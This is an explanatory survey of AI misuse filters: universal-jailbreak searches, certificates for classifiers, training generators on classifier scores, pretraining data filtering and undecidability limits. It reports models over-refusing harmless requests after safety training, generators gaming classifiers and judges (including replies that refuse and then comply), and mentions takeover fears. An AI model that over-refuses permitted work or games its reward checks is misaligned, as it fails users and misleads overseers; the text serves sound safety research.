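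Expert knowledge still helps the search. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared random search with expert-guided search. On the two most vulnerable models it tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Neither kind of search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any field. The leaderboard marks such cases with a ">" sign, meaning that finding a failure costs more than the amount already spent, by an unknown margin.

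The leaderboard also shows that a result for one field or model version may not hold for another. Guided search found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, it found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

Red-teaming can put an upper limit on the effort needed to break a system if someone succeeds, and a rough lower limit for one group of attackers if nobody does. These limits are useful because a filter that a lone amateur can beat in an afternoon poses a different kind of risk from one that takes a funded team several months. But a better idea for an attack can invalidate the lower limit at any time, so developers have to keep running new searches. This is one reason Anthropic has a standing invitation, through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, to look for universal jailbreaks in its deployed systems.

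### Holding back a release

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its classifiers for detecting misuse "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers, which delayed some launches. At the same time, he announced a separate delay in training a new model, which *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) covers.

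The decision makes sense given the bound. A more capable model can do more damage when someone gets past its filter, so λ rises. If α and σ stay the same, the expected loss rises in proportion, even though the classifier is no worse. To keep the loss constant while λ grows tenfold, a developer has to make successful attacks ten times rarer. Yet even a halving of σ from one system to the next is hard to show with the published tests.

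In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks "to precisely zero" and argues that the right choices can make them very small. For misuse, that amounts to a tolerated failure rate against an adversary rather than a guarantee that failures never happen. Amer and colleagues recommend this form of claim. Such a claim would be easier to assess if developers also published the rate, the kind of adversary and the amount of searching they consider sufficient.

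### Certifying a region inside the classifier

A certificate, which is a proof that covers every input in a defined set, could in principle rule out failures on inputs that nobody has thought of, which no amount of searching can do. In image recognition, the set usually consists of pictures that differ imperceptibly from a given one. Text has no obvious equivalent, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. Standard proof methods also give bounds too loose to be useful for large language models, because small approximations accumulate from layer to layer.

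Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid both problems by looking only at the classifier's last step. By then, the classifier has turned the whole text into a long list of numbers, called the text's representation. The last step multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A higher total always gives a higher score.

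The researchers define a region of harm using examples that people already consider harmful. They record each example's representation, which is a list of numbers. The simplest region is a box that runs, for each number in the list, from the lowest value among the harmful examples to the highest. The researchers aim to prove that the classifier would reject every point in the box, including the infinitely many between the examples.

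This takes only one calculation, because the total is lowest at one particular corner. Where a weight is positive, that corner has the lowest allowed value, and where a weight is negative it has the highest. If wᵢ is the weight on the i-th number, lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the box in that direction, and b is the constant, then

lowest total = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If the score at this worst point is above the threshold, every other point in the box also scores above it, and the certificate is complete. Otherwise, the classifier would accept at least one point in the box.

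A hypothetical classifier represents each input as two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and no constant. Three harmful examples have the representations (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 4). Each gives a total of 2 and a score of 0.88, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 catches them all. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 for the first number and from 0 to 4 for the second. Its lowest-scoring corner, (1, 4), has a total of −2 and a score of 0.12, so the filter does not catch everything in the box.

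None of the examples is near that corner. They lie along a slanting line, so an upright box around them contains a lot of empty space. A narrow box tilted to follow the line would pass, since the total is 2 all along the line. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes for this reason, which doesn't affect the correctness of the proof. They also try grouping the examples into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster.

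### Why the boxes failed

The researchers trained three classifiers of different sizes and took 10,000 harmful examples from a collection of toxic statements about groups of people. They also tested each classifier in the ordinary way, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The thresholds below best balance misses against false alarms.

| Classifier | Harmful test examples caught | False alarms | Threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful examples |
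|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 0.48 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

Every arrangement of boxes failed for every classifier. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch all 100 harmful test examples didn't help.

The last column explains much of this. The researchers drew the single boxes around all 10,000 harmful examples, including some that the classifiers already scored close to zero. A box can't pass if it contains an example the classifier misses, however tightly it fits. Llama-3.1-8B looked perfect only because the test was small. By the rule of three, catching 100 out of 100 is consistent with missing up to 3%, or 300 of the 10,000.

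These are failures on real text, so empty space wasn't the only reason the boxes failed. But the researchers could have found the problem without any geometry, by running the classifiers on the 10,000 examples and looking at the lowest scores. They did this afterwards to check that the failed certificates reflected actual failures. The method would be more useful to a developer whose classifier caught all the known examples, because a failed box would then point to possible weaknesses between them.

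Nobody can turn a point in the box back into words, so the worst corner may correspond to a harmful sentence, a harmless one or nothing that anyone could write. Some of the known misses are also debatable. In one published example, the user's message is a list of sexist remarks and the model's reply is an unrelated comment about news articles from Philadelphia. Whether the classifier should have flagged that exchange depends on whether the rule is about what users write or what the model writes.

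Passing would also have guaranteed less than it might seem. When the researchers drew a single box for Llama-3.1-8B from 9,900 examples and tested it on 100 new harmful ones, only 23 fell inside. A certificate for that box would not have covered the other 77. GPT-2's box caught 83 of the 100 new examples but also included a large share of the harmless ones, so the classifier could have passed only by rejecting those as well. Making a box large enough to hold most harmful text tends to bring in harmless text too.

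### Trading certainty for probability

Kezins and colleagues also tried regions without sharp boundaries. They fitted one or more bell-shaped distributions to the harmful representations and calculated how much of the probability lies above the threshold. At the thresholds in the table, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT.

These figures are called probabilistic certificates, but they are closer to estimated detection rates. They apply to harmful examples drawn at random from the fitted cloud, whereas an adversary chooses inputs deliberately. If 20% of the cloud is below the threshold, an adversary will try to find inputs in that 20%.

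The estimates also fit poorly with the direct test. If Llama-3.1-8B missed 20% of harmful examples like those in the test, it would have about a one in five billion chance of catching 100 out of 100. BERT caught 86% in the test but has a certificate for 55%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers kept the calculation manageable by using a cloud that ignores how the numbers in the representation vary together, which may explain part of its mismatch. The percentages seem to depend on the shape of the cloud as well as the quality of the classifier.

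A box certificate, if a classifier ever received one, would cover every input whose representation falls in the box. It wouldn't cover the earlier layers, which determine where an input falls, so an adversary could look for a wording that those layers map outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The certificate would also cover only the kinds of harm in the examples used to build the box, so one built from toxic remarks about groups of people would offer no assurance about chemical weapons.

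### Certifying changes to a prompt

An older approach defines the set of inputs by how the adversary may change the text. Suppose an adversary may add up to 20 tokens of any kind to the end of a harmful prompt. A filter runs its classifier on the prompt as received, then with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the classifier flags any of these 21 versions.

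If the adversary added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the 21 versions is the original prompt. So if the classifier flags the original, the filter also rejects the altered prompt, whichever tokens the adversary added. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier handles the altered text. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed filters of this kind in 2023.

If the classifier catches 95% of unaltered harmful prompts, the filter catches at least 95% of the same prompts with any short ending attached. This worst-case claim still rests on a measured rate, which applies only to prompts like those in the sample.

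The filter requires extra computing and raises more false alarms. It now runs 21 checks on each prompt, any of which could flag a harmless one, so a false alarm rate of 1% per check could rise to as much as 21% per prompt. The number of checks grows much faster if the adversary can insert tokens anywhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to three insertions, the filter would have to check 166,751 versions.

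The certificate covers only additions up to a fixed length. With a limit of 20 tokens, for example, it does not cover an adversary who adds 21. It also does not cover reworded requests or harmful prompts that the classifier misses even with nothing added. People can rephrase a request in countless ways, so the certificate does not cover most of what a real attacker might try.

### Certifying the output for every prompt

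Certificates can also cover every possible prompt if they limit what the system may output. In 2025, Cornelius Emde and colleagues proposed domain certification for systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that should discuss only tax. It uses a second language model, the guide, which is trained only on text about the permitted subject and never sees the user's prompt.

The main model writes a draft, and the system compares two probabilities: how likely the main model was to write that draft in answer to the prompt, and how likely the guide is to write it without any prompt. The system releases the draft only if the first is at most c times the second, where c is a number that the developer chooses. Write G(y) for the guide's probability of a text y. Whatever the prompt,

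chance of releasing y ≤ c·G(y)

If the main model's probability of writing y is below c·G(y), the system releases y with probability below c·G(y). If the main model's probability is above c·G(y), the system never releases y. An adversary can change the main model's probability but not G(y), because the guide doesn't read prompts. If the system may write up to T drafts before giving up, the limit becomes T·c·G(y).

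The limit can be extremely small for a particular long text on a forbidden subject. A guide trained only on tax documents might give a certain page of malware a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Even if c is 10²⁵, no prompt could raise the probability that the system releases that page above 10⁻¹⁷⁵ per draft.

But c has to be large for the chatbot to be useful. The main model receives the question, so it may give a good answer a probability of one in 100,000. The guide doesn't receive the question, and might give the same answer a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The system will reject that answer unless c is at least 10²⁵.

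There are many ways to write malware, and a user who wants some will accept any of them. To limit the chance of releasing *any* malware, the developer has to add up the guide's probabilities for all of it and multiply the sum by c. With c at 10²⁵, the result is below one in 1,000 only if the guide, writing at random, produces malware less than once in 10²⁸ texts. Adversaries can't affect this rate because they can't send the guide a prompt, so the developer can measure it by sampling. By the rule of three, however, showing that the rate is low enough would take about 3 × 10²⁸ samples with no malware among them.

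## Training the generator on the classifier's verdicts

A filter works only while someone is running it. It uses computing power, staff can switch it off by mistake, and anyone who downloads a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without one. Developers would avoid these problems if they could use a good classifier to train a generator that needs no filter. They could try rewarding the generator for outputs that the classifier accepts, or using the classifier to remove dangerous material from the training text. Developers who mainly want to save computing power can instead keep the filter and build the classifier into the generator.

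### The classifier's score as a reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability of harm. At each step, the generator writes eight replies to each of 32 prompts. When the prompt is harmful, a reply's reward is one minus Jev's probability that the reply is harmful. Training then makes replies that score above the average for their prompt more likely, and the others less likely. Over 300 steps, the generator writes 76,800 replies without anyone having to read them.

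A generator can earn this reward by refusing everything, so Lee and colleagues also rewarded it for not refusing harmless prompts. This didn't always prevent over-refusal. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B, one of their two generators, refused 18% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. In two separate training runs, this rose to 48% and 77%. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar over-refusal in models that answer questions about images.

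Ordinary replies got worse too. The other generator, Llama-3.1-8B, won only 23% and 34% of comparisons against its original version. With an extra reward for helpfulness, it won 59% and 53% and gave fewer harmful answers.

### Redwood's change of mind

Redwood Research planned to train its story generator on the classifier's verdicts once the filter worked. By the time it announced the filter's results in May 2022, it no longer thought this step was very important. Making the generator extremely reliable by itself would have required new reinforcement learning algorithms, and the main benefit would have been avoiding the need to draw several continuations.

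The team thought there was an easier way to avoid nearly all of that extra computation. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make the generator 99.9% reliable, and a classifier built into the generator would catch most of the remaining failures. The system would have to regenerate only about one output in a thousand, adding about 0.1% to the computation. Redwood later added a note that such questions were "more subtle than we thought" and that it no longer completely stood by its claims.

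In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* suggested that a trained generator might have been the better end product. The change was part of Ziegler's proposal for a task that only a capable model could fail, and the reason for it was unrelated to cost. Ziegler told Filan that the team hadn't trained the generator against the classifier for its paper.

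There is a good case for Redwood's May 2022 view, because developers who keep the filter in place don't have to verify the generator. If checking outputs takes little compute, they have little reason to remove the filter.

A trained generator writes fewer harmful drafts, so a filter has fewer chances to miss one. If training cuts the rate of harmful drafts from 1% to 0.01% and the filter's miss rate stays the same, the failure rate of a system that refuses when the filter flags a draft falls a hundredfold. The trained behaviour also stays with the weights when someone copies them, although further training can remove it. Developers can train the generator and also keep the filter, as Redwood's proposal did. However, training on a classifier's scores can raise the filter's miss rate.

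### A classifier inside the generator

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its last layer, called a head, uses those numbers to predict the next token. Developers can add a second head that turns the same numbers into a harm score. They train it on labelled examples, as they would a separate classifier. The score is available almost as soon as the generator finishes a reply, because it has already done nearly all the calculation. If the score is above the threshold, the system refuses or generates another reply.

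Redwood hadn't tried combining the generator and classifier, and expected that doing so would reduce quality, hopefully only slightly. It pointed out that several existing models, such as Google's LaMDA, already used the technique. The probes in Anthropic's 2026 system are similar, since they also read the generator's internal calculations. That whole system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude, so Redwood seems to have been right that checking could become cheap.

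A shared head uses what the generator has learned, so it may detect a harm that a small separate classifier would miss. It probably also has the same gaps. If the generator hasn't learned that two drugs are dangerous together, the head is unlikely to flag a reply that recommends combining them.

The order of training also matters. If developers use the classifier head's score as a reward while still adjusting the layers that both heads share, training can raise the reward without making the text safer, by changing the internal activations so that the same text scores better. This can't happen with a separate classifier whose weights stay fixed while the generator trains. Redwood's proposal put the reinforcement learning first and the shared head second, which avoids the problem as long as developers don't train the generator further afterward.

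### How a rare miss becomes common

Even a fixed, separate classifier can become much less reliable when a generator trains on its scores. Suppose a generator writes 100,000 replies to a set of prompts. Of these, 90,000 are harmless, and the classifier gives each a safety score of 0.9. Another 9,999 are harmful and score 0. The last one is harmful but oddly written, and the classifier gives it the maximum score of 1. The classifier therefore misses one in 10,000 harmful replies.

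A simplified form of reinforcement learning multiplies the share of each kind of reply by its reward in every round, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

| Rounds of training | Harmless | Harmful, rejected | Harmful, accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.999% | 0.001% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 99.999% | 0% | 0.001% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 70.5% | 0% | 29.5% | 0.93 |
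| 150 | 1.2% | 0% | 98.8% | 1.00 |

The first round removes all the harm that the classifier can detect. Harmful replies fall from one in ten to one in 81,000, so a developer who stopped there would have a far safer generator. But the remaining harmful replies score 1 and the harmless ones score 0.9, so each further round multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by 1.11. After 150 rounds, almost all of the generator's replies are harmful.

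The developer's original measurement was correct, but it no longer applies after one round. From then on, the miss rate is 100%, because the only harmful outputs left are the kind the classifier accepts. Keeping the same classifier as a filter would block none of them. The average score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that number would think the training was going well.

This happens because the odd reply scores higher than the harmless ones. If it scored 0.85, it might still pass the filter, but its odds would shrink about 300-fold over 100 rounds. But a real generator can write an enormous variety of replies, and longer training gives it more chances to find a harmful one with a very high score. The reward can reinforce such a reply only after the generator writes it during training, so a short run may never find a very rare one.

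*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a learned reward can be accurate on average over the examples people have labelled, yet optimisation can concentrate on outputs whose reward is much too high. A filter alone may accept a harmful output, but it doesn't make the generator more likely to write another.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained others to imitate it, and then optimised a language model to score highly on the imitations. At first, scores from both the stand-in and the imitations rose. With more optimisation, the stand-in's scores fell while the imitations' scores kept rising.

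Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models to solve school maths problems. Another language model, the judge, provided the reward by assessing each solution without seeing the correct answer. A wrong solution that the judge accepts corresponds to a harmful output that a safety classifier misses. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge accepted 26.5% of wrong solutions before training and 86% after 100 to 150 steps. With the same model, the rate for the strongest judge Wang tried rose from 16.1% to 47%.

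No pairing of model and judge improved by more than four percentage points on new maths problems, averaged across its runs, and some got much worse. With one weak judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly all its solutions. When Wang rewarded the larger model for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the poor results were at least partly due to the judges. The wrong solutions that judges accepted typically looked competent. For example, one was correct until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

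These judges were poor from the start, and they graded arithmetic rather than safety. Lee and colleagues got more encouraging results with a real safety classifier, Jev. They labeled the generator's replies with a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, which they kept out of the reward. They then measured the share of all replies to harmful prompts that were harmful but confidently accepted by Jev. This share is the base rate times the miss rate, or p·m.

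In the main run with Llama, the share of outputs that were harmful and that Jev missed fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. It fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven of them. In most runs, training raised m, the share of harmful outputs that Jev missed, as in the example, but it reduced p, the share of outputs that were harmful, by more.

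This result reversed in two runs where Lee and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 for any reply with a harm probability below 0.5 and 0 for the rest. Confidently accepted harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Based on the simple example, we would expect the opposite, since an accept-or-reject reward gives the odd reply no advantage over harmless ones. In the experiment, many of the missed replies probably scored slightly worse than harmless ones. A reward based on the probability would discourage them, but the accept-or-reject reward is the same for a 6% chance of harm as for a 0.1% chance. The accept-or-reject reward also gave all eight replies the same score in 92% of groups, so the generator learned nothing from those groups and made larger adjustments for the others.

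A developer could easily have overlooked the problem, because these two runs lowered the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 28.7% for the original Llama to 16.3% and 16.7%.

After training against WildGuard, an open classifier, the generator produced many replies that began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. When Lee and colleagues used a third model, gpt-oss, to judge the replies, confidently accepted harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run. They found no such rise with Qwen3Guard, because it labelled only 18 of 310 suspect replies as unsafe.

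All these percentages depend heavily on which model labels the replies. Two people read a sample of replies that Jev had confidently accepted and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and in their final labels, they marked only 13.3% as harmful. The two readers often disagreed, so many of these replies were probably borderline. The true number of harmful replies accepted may be several times smaller than Qwen3Guard's counts.

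None of the runs produced a generator that was safe to use without a filter. The safest generator still gave harmful answers to five of HarmBench's 300 requests.

Christiano, who proposed the injury project, now regards the gaming of rewards as an urgent danger. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Wang's maths experiment is a small, harmless example of such gaming, but it offers no evidence about whether or how soon a takeover might happen.

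### Limiting over-optimisation

Over-optimisation makes misses easier to find. In the example, people would have to label about 270,000 accepted replies before training to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. After 50 rounds, about 1,400 would be enough. Developers can therefore pause the training, label a sample of accepted replies, retrain the classifier on its mistakes and continue. Redwood recommended frequent retraining for a similar reason, after its contractors kept reusing the same few tricks. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) reports that repeating this cycle can reduce over-optimisation, with diminishing returns.

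Developers can also average the scores of several classifiers. If the odd reply in the example gets 1 from one classifier and 0.1 from two others, its average is 0.4, and the generator soon stops producing it. The extra computation matters less here than in a filter, because the added classifiers run only during training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports that Ramé and colleagues used a related method, averaging the weights of several reward models, and found less gaming on held-out tests.

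Averaging several classifiers can't remove a blind spot they all share. In a set of replies labelled by people, Lee and colleagues found 30 harmful ones that the classifier Jev confidently accepted. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of these, though independent errors would have produced only about three, and WildGuard missed 16.

A classifier that developers keep out of the reward can warn them when its verdicts start to differ from the reward classifier's. For example, gpt-oss revealed the trick of refusing first and answering afterwards. But when a held-out classifier finds nothing wrong, that is only weak evidence that the replies are harmless. People judged ten of the replies that Jev confidently accepted to be harmful, and the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of those ten. Developers who repeatedly pick the training run that the held-out classifier rates highest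 also begin to optimise against that classifier.

A fourth remedy is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. With the usual penalty, whose strength is β, the ideal result of training multiplies each output's original probability by

e^(reward/β)

and then rescales. At β = 0.1, the odd reply in the example ends up at about one in 33,000, and the harm that the classifier rejects falls to about one in 73,000. At β = 0.01, the odd reply makes up about 20% of the output. A stronger penalty is therefore safer against misses, but if it is too strong the generator keeps more of its old, detectable harm. Developers can't calculate the best value without knowing what the classifier misses and how highly it scores those outputs.

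### Removing dangerous text before training

A generator has less opportunity to exploit a classifier if developers use the classifier only to choose the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by filtering out text related to biological weapons. A program first searched each document for listed terms, and about 92% of documents passed without further checks. In one version, a classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

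A false alarm does little harm at this stage, because the generator learns from one document fewer. O'Brien and colleagues could therefore use a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, more than 8% of the total. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models did no better than chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

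Useful knowledge often appears close to the knowledge that developers want to remove, sometimes in the same document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve ability in biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced biology ability less than removing documents did.

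The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could match it with about one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, an unfiltered model needed about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable drop on other subjects. Mislabelled text made the filtering less effective, but a stricter threshold made up for much of this, given enough computing power for training.

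### Whether the knowledge comes back

Someone who has the weights can try to restore the missing knowledge with further training. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. They note that this is still not a lot in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power.

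Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtering alone can be much easier to undo. They also used medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models with up to about a billion parameters. Their method filters out documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They compared this with token filtering and with unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge after training.

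| Method, largest model | Increase in loss on medical questions | Increase in loss on biology questions | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with reverse steps | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

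Loss measures how badly a model predicts the right answers, so a large increase is desirable for medicine but not for biology. All four methods made the model somewhat worse at biology. The reverse steps made filtering about 20 times harder to undo and left the model only slightly worse at biology than document filtering alone did. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text.

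The gap between 0.10 million tokens here and 300 million in the earlier study is probably due largely to differences in what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi counted the knowledge as restored when the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model could. A model may quickly get better at this by picking up the vocabulary and style of such articles. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, which is closer to what a person seeking dangerous help would need. The studies also used models of different sizes and covered different subjects.

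An attacker may not need to train the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. None of the safeguards they tested withstood further training combined with supplied documents. The filtered models' ability to use supplied documents could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could supply sensitive documents only to customers it trusts.

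Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text has sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. For the same reason, filtering would have been a poor way to enforce Redwood's rule against injuries. A model can work out how to describe a stabbing from what it has read about knives and bodies, and without that reading it would be of little use for fiction.

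Hacking draws on both specialised knowledge and general programming skill. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, because it planned to let anyone download the weights. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the cuts covered both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The failure rate therefore doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

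The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. The new model was far better at hacking even without the removed material, probably because Moonshot had also made it much better at programming. To remove the rest of its hacking ability, Moonshot might have had to give up much of what its customers wanted.

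## Which rules a filter can enforce exactly

Better training data, larger classifiers and longer searches for failures could improve almost every result so far, but some limits apply to any filter a computer can run, whether trained or written by hand. Amer and colleagues prove when a filter can be exact, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Whether this is possible depends only on the rule and on what the generator can produce, so improving the filter's design cannot change it.

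### Decidable rules

In this formal model, the generator is a program that computes an output from a prompt and a seed, the string of random choices it uses. The rule is a fixed set of forbidden strings. The filter is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always halts with a verdict.

A rule is *decidable* if some algorithm can take any string and correctly report whether the rule forbids it. The algorithm must always finish, but it may be extremely slow. For example, "No output may contain the word 'bomb'" is decidable because a program can search the whole string for the word.

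Suppose the generator can produce every finite string, given the right prompt and seed. Amer and colleagues prove two things:

1. An exact filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable.
2. If the rule is undecidable, every filter gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. A sound filter blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive filter passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

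If an algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks a rule, a filter can run that algorithm on each output and classify every one correctly.

For the other half, suppose we have an exact filter and want to know whether the rule forbids some string w. We run the generator on every combination of prompt and seed in turn until it produces w. This search must end because the generator can produce every string. We then give the filter w and the prompt that produced it, and the verdict is correct because the filter is exact. This works for any w, so the procedure is an algorithm that decides the rule. We have to search for a prompt because the filter reads the prompt too, and it only has to be right about outputs the generator can produce from that prompt.

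The second statement follows from the same procedure. Suppose the rule is undecidable, but the procedure gives the wrong answer for only 500 strings. Adding a table of 500 corrections to the procedure would produce a program that decides the rule, which is impossible. This holds even if nobody knows what belongs in the table, because such a program would still exist. The same argument rules out any other finite number of errors. A sound filter never misses anything forbidden, so all of its infinitely many errors are false alarms.

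A filter that is itself a language model has the same limit, even if it makes random choices. Amer and colleagues show that if a rule is undecidable, any randomized filter that always finishes will be wrong at least half the time on some output. Running the filter repeatedly and taking a majority vote would not reliably correct that error.

Training a generator to need no filter doesn't avoid the problem either. For some rules, no program can list all the permitted outputs, so a generator that never breaks such a rule will leave out infinitely many outputs that the rule permits.

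If a rule forbids infinitely many strings, as even a ban on the word "bomb" does, no algorithm can always tell from a filter's code whether the filter is sound. Developers can still prove that a particular filter is sound, and for a simple word search the proof is short.

### Wording, truth, programs and recipients

Rules about wording are the easiest to enforce exactly. A simple program can check for a list of banned phrases in one pass through the text, and it can use some context, such as whether a second word follows the first. Checking that every opening bracket is closed, the task that Redwood considered after its injury project, needs more memory, but a program can still always get it right. The weakness of these rules is that people can express the same harmful idea in other words.

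A rule against false statements is much harder to enforce exactly, even in arithmetic. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to statements about whole numbers that use addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number", for example "every whole number is the sum of four squares". It implies that no program can list all the true statements of this kind without also listing a false one. With an exact filter, a program could do this by checking every statement and listing those that passed. So no exact filter exists if the generator can write every such statement.

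A filter can still classify many statements correctly. A better theorem prover would settle more, but any given program would leave infinitely many undecided. The difficulty also depends on the subject. For example, an algorithm can decide every statement that uses addition but not multiplication.

The halting problem limits how exactly a filter can enforce rules about what a program does. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applied the algorithm to its own code and then did the opposite of what the algorithm predicted, running forever if the answer was "stops" and stopping if the answer was "runs forever". The algorithm would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave.

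A program that carries out a long calculation and then deletes the user's files will delete them only if the calculation ends. An exact filter against file-deleting programs would have to determine whether it ends. Since the calculation could be anything, the filter would have to solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The same reasoning rules out an exact filter for any rule that depends only on programs' actions, as long as the rule forbids some programs and permits others. This is a version of Rice's theorem, from 1953. The usual version is about the result a program returns, but Amer and colleagues restate it for actions because a program can do harm without ever returning a result.

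It is easier to confirm that a program is harmful than that it is safe. Someone who runs a harmful program for long enough will eventually see the forbidden action. But a safe program may run forever without the observer ever learning that it will stay safe. A filter has to give a verdict in finite time, so it can't wait indefinitely to see whether the action occurs.

The last kind of rule forbids messages that lead their recipient to do something harmful. Amer and colleagues consider an idealised recipient that can carry out any program in a message exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Judging messages to this recipient is at least as hard as judging programs, so the rule is undecidable. They say the result doesn't apply to persuasion, because people don't follow instructions this way. Predicting what a person will do with an answer is hard for more ordinary reasons, such as not knowing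 who the person is or what they want.

### Outputs with a length limit

Real language models have a maximum output length, so they can't produce every finite string, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Their set of possible outputs is finite, so an exact filter exists for any rule. A program could in principle store the right verdict for every output in a table.

The table may be enormous. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible outputs. For an undecidable rule, Amer and colleagues also prove that no single algorithm can take any length limit and write the exact filter for it. However, they point out that this doesn't make the filter for a particular limit impossible or computationally hard to find. A short program might do the same job as the table.

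The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt anyone who offers a general method for making perfect filters, for any rule and any length, but a poor reason to say that a particular chatbot can't have one. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had earlier used Rice's theorem to argue that a filter can't reliably detect harmful program code. They concede that the result "does not technically apply" to real computers, which have limited memory, but cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

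### Programs with a time limit

A filter can determine exactly whether a program will take a forbidden action if it can calculate the program's running time from its text. The filter runs the program in isolation for that long and checks whether the action occurs. The test may take as much computation as running the program normally, and it has to use the same input the program will receive later. If the program will read a web page tomorrow, the filter can't run this test today because the page's future contents are unknown.

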